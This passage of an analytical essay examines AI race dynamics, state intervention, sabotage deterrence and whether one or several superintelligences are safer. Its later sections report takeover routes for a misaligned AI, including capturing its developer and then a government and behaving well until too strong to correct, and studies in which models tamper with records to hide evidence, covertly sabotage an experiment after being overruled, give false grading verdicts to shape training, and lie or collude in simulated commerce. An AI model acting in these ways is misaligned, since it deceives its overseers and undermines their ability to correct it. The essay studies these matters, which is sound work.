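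If production was the obstacle, the case is evidence that even a four-year lead in a single decisive technology may be too short to bring dominance. A lead in AI could be broader, though, since a superintelligence might speed up the design of bombs, aircraft and factories together. If restraint was the obstacle, we can learn little from the case about a misaligned AI, which may not share that restraint.

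### Ten trillion dollars

Christiano's 2014 figure of a 10,000-fold gain in productivity was for a team with $1 billion trying to match $10 trillion. Budgets have grown since then. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, companies worldwide were spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and one forecast has AI investment approaching $1 trillion a year by 2027. A project with a quarter of the cloud total would have roughly $100 billion a year.

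We can use the ratio formula for a lead to convert the gain into time, assuming that the rest of the world's AI stays at the level the project's AI had reached when the lead began.

| Yearly budget | Gain needed to match $10 trillion | Lead needed if capability doubles every 4 months | Lead needed if it doubles every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 10,000-fold | 53 months | 13 months |
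| $100 billion | 100-fold | 27 months | 7 months |
| $410 billion | 24-fold | 18 months | 5 months |
| $1 trillion | 10-fold | 13 months | 3 months |

The last two rows are industry totals, so they would apply only if a government or a monopoly controlled the whole industry. At today's pace, a $100 billion project would need to be more than two years ahead, which is several times any measured lead. If capability doubled every month, the project would need to be seven months ahead. American developers now have about that lead over Chinese developers, but not over each other.

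Ten trillion dollars is only about a tenth of world output. Davidson's condition for outgrowing everyone else is matching half of world output. To do that, the project would need a gain five times as large, which would take a lead about nine months longer at today's pace, or about two months longer if capability doubled every month.

Christiano's point that the rest of the world does far more research than any one project still holds for a project with $100 billion, but less strongly than for one with $1 billion. Most of the world would also take up new AI more slowly than Birch does, so Alder might need a shorter lead than the table suggests. On the other hand, the gain in the table applies to everything a budget buys. If Alder's AI makes its research a hundred times as productive, Alder still has no more steel, electricity or factories than before.

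## How governments and rival developers change the outcome

The calculations so far assume that nobody intervenes in the race between Alder and Birch. In practice, governments and rival developers would react once they saw how far ahead Alder was. Most reactions take months to organise, so whether they come in time depends on the length of the interval. Three years is enough for nearly all of them, but a final phase of three weeks is enough only for those prepared in advance.

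### When a state steps in

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects a government to try to nationalise any project on its territory that it believes is close to takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project through theft, bribery, threats or conquest, or destroy it if that failed. The government would have to notice the takeoff in time to do any of this, and a very fast one might be over before officials understood what was happening.

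If the state takes over Alder alone, there is still one leader, under a new owner. If it merges Alder with Birch, the lead over foreign rivals grows. Suppose Alder and Birch have equally many chips, and a foreign developer, Cedar, has half as many as either and starts four months late. In the toy model of the software loop, if Alder needs 12 months to reach the ceiling, Cedar finishes 16 months after it. The merged project has twice Alder's chips and needs only six months, so Cedar finishes 22 months behind. Merging therefore makes a single winner more likely, if it takes effect early enough. If combining the two firms takes a year, Alder will have finished alone by then.

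States have built such projects before, but not quickly. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Taking over a working AI company should be faster than building factories from nothing. Some commentators already want governments to do this. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government management or ownership.

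### Eighteen days in June

The closest thing to a precedent for state intervention came in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled both for everyone.

The government did not order Anthropic to shut the models down, although people often describe what happened as a government shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model anywhere in the world or giving any "foreign person" access to it. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's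 own foreign staff. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It withdrew the controls on 30 June. Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity (The Straits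 Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

The episode shows that a state can act within hours when it already has a legal tool. A Commerce official told Congress that the order neither needed nor received review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). The tool may not survive a court challenge, though. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a foreign user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that the company has exported anything. A customer made this argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

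This episode is weaker evidence for Bostrom's prediction, because the government reacted to a specific flaw in a product already on sale, and it took over neither the company nor the weights. If a project had kept its best system private, officials would have had nothing similar to react to unless they had inspectors inside. They may see models earlier in future, since an executive order of 2 June provides for government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release.

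The effect of export controls on the race is ambiguous. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the 18-day shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. But 18 days is less than a tenth of the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones, and the shutdown did not stop all of Anthropic's research. A lasting ban on foreign access would probably widen the gap, because foreign rivals could no longer train on the models' answers. At the US government's request, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

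### Pooling by those behind

Followers can also pool their chips. Suppose Birch and Cedar each have half as many chips as Alder and start four months late, and Alder's passage takes 12 months. Separately, each finishes 16 months after Alder. If they pool their chips from the start, they finish four months after Alder, and if they don't agree on terms until month 12, they finish eight months after. If Alder's passage takes only three months, an agreement at month 12 comes too late to help, because each follower would have finished alone by month 10.

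Pooling efforts reduces the number of developers but raises the chance that at least two blocs reach superintelligence close together. Partners must share their secrets and, once the system exists, agree on who directs it. That is easier for firms under one government than for countries that expect to be rivals afterwards.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state considering such a bid would expect its rivals to disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as strikes on its data centres.

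The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can notice the bid, decide to act and carry out the attack before the leader can protect itself. If these steps take three months, one month and two weeks, sabotage can stop a leader whose final phase lasts a year, but it comes far too late if that phase lasts three weeks. A rival could act on earlier signs, such as the construction of a very large data centre, but it would then be attacking something that looks like ordinary business, and the leader would have good reason to retaliate.

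Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise this problem in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war to stop "ostensibly harmless activity" by a country with nuclear weapons, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney likewise argued in a 2025 reply to the proposal that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead asked what would have to change for the threat to deter anyone.

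A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate after it. A rival in the AI race has to stop the leader from building superintelligence, and retaliation may be impossible once the leader has it. Ruining a three-month training run delays the leader by only about three months, and the software that its AI has already written survives in copies, so rivals would have to repeat the sabotage for as long as the race lasted. If both sides can sabotage each other, neither finishes far ahead, and perhaps neither finishes at all, but if only one side can, it could keep everyone else behind and win alone.

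### Agreed limits

An agreement to limit development would keep several powers roughly level if they all complied. Reaching one may take years, judging by the history of arms control. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on banning nuclear tests in October 1958 and signed a partial ban in August 1963. The ban left out underground tests, partly because the three countries couldn't agree on how to inspect for them.

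Limits on AI would also be hard to verify, because improvements in software are harder to count than warheads. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI published figures for how well successive base models predict text, and proposed that developers use this measure to help pace their progress. This would require each developer to report honestly on models that outsiders can't test. Rendall and colleagues say that better software will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a limit on chips would become less effective over time. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which could succeed even if every other kind of cooperation failed.

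An agreement can also come once it is clear who will win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the US to offer China a deal when a US win is clear. China would accept limits in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. One power would then dominate with the consent of the others. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would wait quietly while the US pulled ahead. They also doubt that the US government would treat safety as an important goal once it had won.

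### Acting on the belief in a winner

The length of the interval affects what rivals can do, and their beliefs about its length affect how they behave, even if those beliefs are wrong. Amadori and colleagues collect statements from people who expect the first to superintelligence to dominate. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. That hasn't happened so far, since different companies have kept taking first place on Epoch's index.

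Governments have taken up the idea of a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. They note that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be racing towards superintelligence. They also note that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. But they fear that China may start racing because Americans keep saying that it already is.

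### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such a belief affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

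If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team's best choice of safety is:

safety = *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity both lower it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

safety = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The leader can't be safer than this, because the second team would then gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The table gives the chance of disaster for *μ* = 1, including when each team knows only its own capability.

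| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team cuts corners when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But with moderate enmity, teams that know everyone's capability do a little better than teams that know only their own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can take precautions. If capability counts for several times as much as safety, teams that know only their own capability do better.

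In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the worst enemy. Suppose instead that a disaster is worth −*C*. With public capabilities, the leader's safety becomes lead × (1 + *C*) ÷ *e*. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is total (*e* = 1), safety rises from 0.1 when *C* is 0 to 0.5 when *C* is 4. Enmity still makes the race more dangerous, but the level of danger depends heavily on how much the racers fear a disaster.

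A short passage to superintelligence turns the same lead in months into a larger gap in capability, which lets the leader be more careful. But it also makes losing look more like permanent subjection, which raises enmity between rivals and pushes them to be less careful. If several teams are nearly level, only the second effect remains.

### When a pause can hold

A May 2026 model starts from the possibility that disaster is worse than defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *C* is again the cost of catastrophe. If its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause too when:

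*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ *σ*)) × *P* − 1

Here *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and *σ* is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost at which a mutual pause holds | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
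| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. When the loser keeps 30% of the prize, 0.8 times is enough. Between the two thresholds, both states would rather pause together than race, but each has to trust the other to pause. A lead makes a pause harder. If one state is 0.1 ahead in capability, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the leader pauses once a catastrophe is 0.4 times as bad as victory is good, but the follower pauses only at 2.8 times.

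The thresholds depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. At a 5% risk, the 1.6 threshold rises to 2.9. The thresholds also depend on the less obvious assumption that somebody still wins when both states pause. In the model, pausing means developing superintelligence with maximum safety.

Suppose a pause means nobody builds superintelligence, and each state keeps what it has now, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the agreement wins for certain and gets 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, so it has no reason to cheat if *C* is at least 2.3, whatever the value of *W*. A smaller winner's advantage no longer reduces the temptation to cheat, unless it also makes winning worth less. It still reduces the harm to a state whose rival cheats, which makes the pause less risky to join.

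Roussel and colleagues think people are coming to see catastrophe as more harmful, and cite polls, open letters and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This is indirect evidence of how the leaders of two states weigh catastrophe against defeat, which determines the outcome in the model. Rendall and colleagues see little concern about misaligned superintelligence in the current US administration.

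### Rapid shifts and war

A state that expects to lose the race might start a war while it still can. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have done this before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon explained part of the logic in 1995. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. In a war today, each has an even chance of winning it all, and fighting costs each of them 20, so war is worth 30 to each. Either state would normally accept any settlement that gave it more than 30.

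Suppose Alder's AI is about to cut Birch's country's chance of winning a war from 50% to 10%. A war next year would then be worth −10 to Birch's country, so Alder's country could demand nearly everything. Alder's country can promise today to be generous, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, so Birch's country does better by fighting now. If the same shift took twenty years, Birch's country's chance of winning would fall by only two points a year. It would keep most of its share for a long time and have much less reason to fight.

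The conclusion depends on how destructive war would be. If both sides have nuclear weapons and fighting would inflict losses of 90 on each, war is worth −40 to Birch's country even today, so it has no reason to start one. Rendall and colleagues accept that this is a reason for doubt, as is the likelihood that politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They reply that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the US and China.

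War could also start by mistake. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may believe it would win, and one side may not know that the other has already broken into its computer systems. Rendall and colleagues think even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

If a state chooses war only when a shift in power is both visible and fast, a final phase of six months to a year may be more likely to cause war than one of three weeks. A three-week phase inside a secret project could be over before any foreign government confirmed it was happening. The longer phase, with published results and new data centres that satellites can see, gives a rival time to become frightened and prepare an attack, but hardly enough time to negotiate a treaty.

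## One misaligned leader or several systems

If no treaty, sabotage or war stops Alder in time, the outcome depends on its system's goals. Suppose the system has goals that its developers didn't intend and don't know about. Nothing can match Alder's system unless Birch also has a superintelligence, which may be able to help if it doesn't have the same flaw.

### When the only superintelligence is misaligned

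Bostrom's case for expecting catastrophe starts from the orthogonality thesis. *Superintelligence* defines this as the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a system doesn't come to care about people just by getting cleverer. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that systems with very different final goals will seek many of the same means to them, such as resources. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a university's diagram of Bostrom's reasoning, gives his conclusion that a superintelligence would probably take control of all of Earth's resources, treat humans as mere means to its goals, and so end human civilisation as we know it.

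With several superintelligences, another one might interrupt a takeover attempt at any stage. Birch's system could notice that Alder's was secretly buying chips, lock it out of the power grid or threaten to retaliate. If Alder's system has no equal, only people and weaker AI can try to stop it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, argues that an agent with a decisive edge can make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. For example, police and banks may be unable to enforce a court order against Alder if its system controls their computers.

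The defenders would also be far behind. If capability doubles every month and they are four months behind, their AI would be one-sixteenth as capable as the leader's. Some may not have even this weaker AI. If Alder has been selling access, hospitals, banks and armies may be running copies of the system they need to defend against.

The mistake would also be hard to correct. Developers today often repair a model's faults after users or testers find them, and the model can't stop them from retraining it. A dominant system could stop them, and would have a reason to, because a version of itself with different goals wouldn't pursue its present ones. For the same reason, a misaligned system that understood its situation might behave well until it was too strong to stop, so the takeover could be the first clear sign of the fault. A short final phase makes this worse because Alder's staff have less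 time to find the fault in a weaker version.

### Would it use the advantage?

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human group might not use a decisive advantage. Its members may not want to risk what they already have. Many people also follow moral rules that forbid killing, whatever the gain. The members have to fear each other, since a coalition strong enough to seize power may contain a smaller one that can seize it from the rest. And they may doubt that their advantage is as large as it looks. Bostrom thinks these restraints could be much weaker in an AI.

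Dialogue Review illustrates the first restraint with the observation that a state will rarely, if ever, risk all its territory to gain another 10%. How much this caution matters depends on how an agent values resources. Suppose an agent owns a share *s* of the world's resources, and a bid for control wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise loses everything. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the bid is worthwhile when:

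*p* > *s*

If value rises in proportion to resources, a system with 1% of the world's resources would bid for the rest at any chance of success above 1%. If value rises only with the square root of resources, the threshold is the square root of its share, or 10%. If every doubling of resources is worth the same to the system, losing everything is infinitely bad, so it would never bid unless success were certain.

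A participant in Grace's reading group applied this to the Cold War. The US would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world dominance and destruction, but an AI that was not averse to risk, was not bound by moral rules, and wanted resources far beyond Earth might accept. Copies of one AI that share the same goals would also have less reason than human plotters to fear betrayal.

These arguments assume a system with stable, large-scale goals. Nobody knows whether training will produce such systems, and a system trained on human writing might pick up human caution or moral rules. But Bostrom's comparison needs only a difference in likelihood. If Alder's system is the only superintelligence, one decision to use its advantage is enough.

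### Taking the company first

AIs could begin a takeover with the company that built or bought them, rather than with an attack on the rest of the world. Kokotajlo describes this route in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In his scenario, the company then gains control of the US government through lobbying and activism, both aided by its technology, and perhaps "some skullduggery". He thinks it is common for small entities to gain control of large ones.

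On this route, Alder's system never has to be stronger than a state, but it does have to be more persuasive than the other people and organisations that officials listen to. Christiano calculates that a project would need a huge rise in productivity to match ten trillion dollars, but this matters less if the system can gain control of a government that already has the money and an army.

The reading group compared an AI takeover to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. One participant pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that European diseases accounted for much of their success, and that many local people had joined the Spaniards in the mistaken belief that they would benefit. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions,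 with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge when the war was over.

The early steps would look to outsiders like the ordinary success of a well-connected firm, and Alder's own managers might not realise that they had lost control. State intervention might not help, because a government that nationalised Alder to keep it in check would give the misaligned system the place inside the state that it was seeking.

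Lobbying and elections take months or years, so this route doesn't fit into a three-week final phase unless the AI began much earlier. A longer interval gives the AI enough time, but it gives journalists, regulators and competing firms more time to notice. Birch would also be lobbying the same officials with its own AI.

### When the one leader is aligned

If a single leader were successfully aligned, the benefits would also extend to the whole world. Another participant in Grace's group imagined a superintelligence whose goal was to let human development continue normally, except for blocking catastrophes. If somebody secretly built a dangerous AI, the superintelligence would sabotage the project or contain the AI. It might only have to interfere with the project's hardware, without attacking any people.

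An aligned first system could greatly reduce the total risk by preventing later failures. Suppose somebody builds a new superintelligence every year, each has an independent 90% chance of being aligned, and one misaligned system is enough to ruin everything. The chance of getting through ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the first system would prevent later failures when aligned, the world takes the 10% risk only once.

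The leader would have to stay aligned as it improved itself, and keep enough of an advantage to police everyone else. Whose wishes it follows also matters. A system that obeyed Alder's managers would give them a dictator's power, with none of the usual limits on how long a dictatorship can last.

### One in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several systems, and explain why with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and will advocate for humanity.

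Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity could survive in a world with several systems as long as a critical mass of them were aligned. If fewer were aligned, people might still have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But the systems might also fight long and ruinous wars, they warn, with humans as "civilian casualties". They prefer several systems only tentatively, and accept that a single gamble on one system could be safer if such wars were likely enough.

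The safety of the second world depends on the critical mass, the number of aligned systems people need to survive. If there are 100 independent systems, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%. If five are enough, a large population is far safer than a single leader with the same 10% chance. If people need 20, the large population has only a 0.2% chance of providing them, and the single leader is fifty times more likely to be aligned. A large population makes the aligned share predictably close to 10%, which helps only if that share is enough to reach the critical mass.

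### Five systems

In the same comparison with five systems and better odds, suppose each system is 90% likely to be aligned, independently of the others.

If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, catastrophe happens only if all five are misaligned, so the chance of safety is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. If one misaligned system is enough to cause catastrophe, all five must be aligned, and the chance of safety is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a single leader, it is 90%. The table also covers the case in which a majority must be aligned, and repeats the calculations for systems that are each only 10% likely to be aligned.

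| | Each 90% likely to be aligned | Each 10% likely to be aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single leader | 90% | 10% |
| Five systems, one aligned is enough | 99.999% | 41% |
| Five systems, at least three must be aligned | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Five systems, one misaligned ruins everything | 59% | 0.001% |

If a good outcome requires most of the systems to be aligned, several systems are safer than one when each is more likely than not to be aligned, and more dangerous when each is more likely to be misaligned.

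Which row applies depends on whether defence or attack has the advantage. If Birch's system can repair software faults, spot fraud and guard laboratories faster than Alder's can exploit them, that one system may protect a lot of people. But if a misaligned system can release an engineered disease more easily than anyone can stop it, a single such system is enough to cause a disaster. Defence could have the advantage in some fields while attack has it in others, and the world's safety would then depend on the field where defence is weakest.

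This is a problem for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think it fairly likely that attacks will be quicker than defences. If so, their own model, in which a system tries to disable its rival before the rival is ready, often leaves one winner even when several systems compete. If all five systems are equally likely to strike first, and the first to strike wins, the winner is aligned 90% of the time, the same as with a single leader. If the aligned systems refuse to strike first, a misaligned system wins whenever there is one, and the chance of an aligned winner falls to 59%.

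These calculations all assume that the five systems succeed or fail independently. If instead they either all have the same flaw or all lack it, and there is a 90% chance that they lack it, the figure is 90% in every row, so the four extra systems make no difference.

Reality is probably somewhere between a fully shared outcome and full independence. In a simple model, all five systems share one outcome with probability *c* and are otherwise independent. The chance of safety is then *c* × 90% plus (1 − *c*) times the chance of safety if they are independent.

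| Chance that all five share one outcome | One aligned is enough | One misaligned ruins everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 62% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 90% | 91% | 87% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Correlated failure raises the risk if defence has the advantage and lowers it if attack does. Where defence is strong, even a 10% chance that the systems share one outcome raises the risk of losing everything from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

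### Why systems might be alike

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced systems would probably be so similar that all of them would be aligned or none would. Training a system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one will run many copies and adapt them to new jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train their own. Those that train their own, such as a state that can't rely on a foreign supplier, will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. If the first system is good at helping to build its successors, their goals will tend to be similar to its own. He expected that developers willing to take more risk would arrive too late to matter.

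One critic agreed that developers would use similar methods, but thought alignment would depend heavily on the last stage of training, when developers use specialized data to adapt a system to a particular job. Hubinger replied that this stage mostly points a general system towards a task and doesn't change its underlying goals. Others expected developers to try many different approaches while nobody knew how to align a system.

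Hubinger's second reason hasn't held among the leading companies, which have kept training their own models. His third seems to have held up better, since followers often learn from the leaders' papers, weights and model outputs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds a reason that doesn't depend on copying. Misalignment often comes from a reward that measures the wrong thing, and any developer can make that mistake. The paper therefore recommends that developers treat serious misalignment in a rival's model as evidence about their own.

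### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models from one public leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

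Using models from different companies helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on about two percentage points more of their shared errors than other pairs did. Accuracy mattered more, and by the study's regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on about 74% of their shared errors.

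Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on hiring, with 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of this increase is legitimate, since an applicant who is bad at the job would be bad at it in every firm. But applicants still had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

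Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for how often two accurate models would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure is the share of the remaining 18% on which they also match, with two different wrong answers counted as a disagreement.

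Goel and colleagues then had some models grade the answers of others. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). This is a concern for anyone who hopes that Birch's system will keep watch on Alder's, because neither system will report an error that both make.

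However, two systems could make many of the same factual errors without sharing a misaligned goal. Models may give the same wrong answer on an exam because the question is misleading, or because they were trained on the same mistaken web page.

### Similar misconduct

Tests of behaviour address the question more directly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated jobs and looked for misconduct. They published the work on a blog run by Anthropic, one of the six. In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an AI agent to help close it down, and the company's records contain a suspicious payment to him. The table shows the number of runs, out of 20, in which each model tampered with the records in a way that could hide the evidence.

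| Developer | Runs with tampering, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V4: 20 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 19 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 17; GPT-5.5: 13 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 13; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 0 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 8; Opus 4.7: 3; Opus 4.5: 2; Opus 4.8: 1; Sonnet 4.6: 0 |

Models from all six developers did it at least once, but individual models' rates ranged from never to always in the same scenario. Two versions of Google's Flash model differed by 13 runs out of 20, which suggests that training choices within one company matter a great deal.

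In another scenario, an agent in an AI laboratory objected to an experiment and its managers overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team. So models from different developers shared a tendency to overrule people, but nearly all the concealment came from one model.

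Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They searched for scenarios that produced misconduct, often by trying them on particular models first, so a model's low rate may only mean that they hadn't found one that worked on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

In a third experiment, models from one developer shared a failure. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions, in cases where it had refused on ethical grounds. They told the judges that a verdict of "non-compliant" would train future models not to refuse in this way. Five Claude models gave the false verdict, "compliant", in 62% to 86% of cases, while four models from other developers did so in 1% to 14%. When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that a "non-compliant" verdict would have the opposite effect,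 its rate of false verdicts fell from 74% to 3%. The AI that had refused was also a Claude model, and the cases involved values that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend, so different cases might have led another company's models to give false verdicts. But if Alder used five versions of its own system to check one another, this experiment suggests that they could all make the same false report for the same reason.

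Other studies differ on how much the developer matters. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents do business with one another in long simulations, and some of their emails contain lies, manipulation or proposals to collude. Every model sent at least one such email in at least half of its runs. The average rates of such emails were 15% for Anthropic's models, 12% for Google's and 11% for OpenAI's. These gaps are not evidence of a difference between the companies, because rates varied so much among each developer's own models that averages over a handful of them would normally differ by about five points by chance.

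*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) gives some evidence that model families differ in how they misbehave. Misaligned behaviour was common in mainstream models, with failure rates above 85% for several, but its type varied with the model family. Some families showed opposite tendencies in scenarios about loyalty and scenarios about self-preservation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found every family weak against inputs designed to make it misbehave. An attacker who found a way to turn Alder's system might therefore have a good chance of turning Birch's as well.

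These experiments measure conduct in staged situations, not lasting goals, so they don't give a value for *c* in the table of five systems. They still make both ends of the table look unlikely. Misconduct appears in every developer's models, which would be surprising if the systems were fully independent, but its rates and types differ too much for one shared flaw to explain everything.

### Traits that pass through training data

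Followers that train on a leader's answers might also copy its faults. Some would be visible in the answers, and Birch could remove them. But researchers have found that others can pass through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, checked how widely it occurs.

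Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician, then had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering the lists, they trained a "student" on 10,000 of them. In the most extreme case, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on lists from a teacher without the preference. Inspecting the data might not have revealed the difference, since for one animal preference a simple classifier could hardly tell the two kinds of list apart.

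The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and the students' preference for a few animals fell. Van der Weijden and colleagues don't know what protects Ministral, but they think it is worth finding out. They tested only preferences, although the study they repeated had also found that misalignment could be transmitted.

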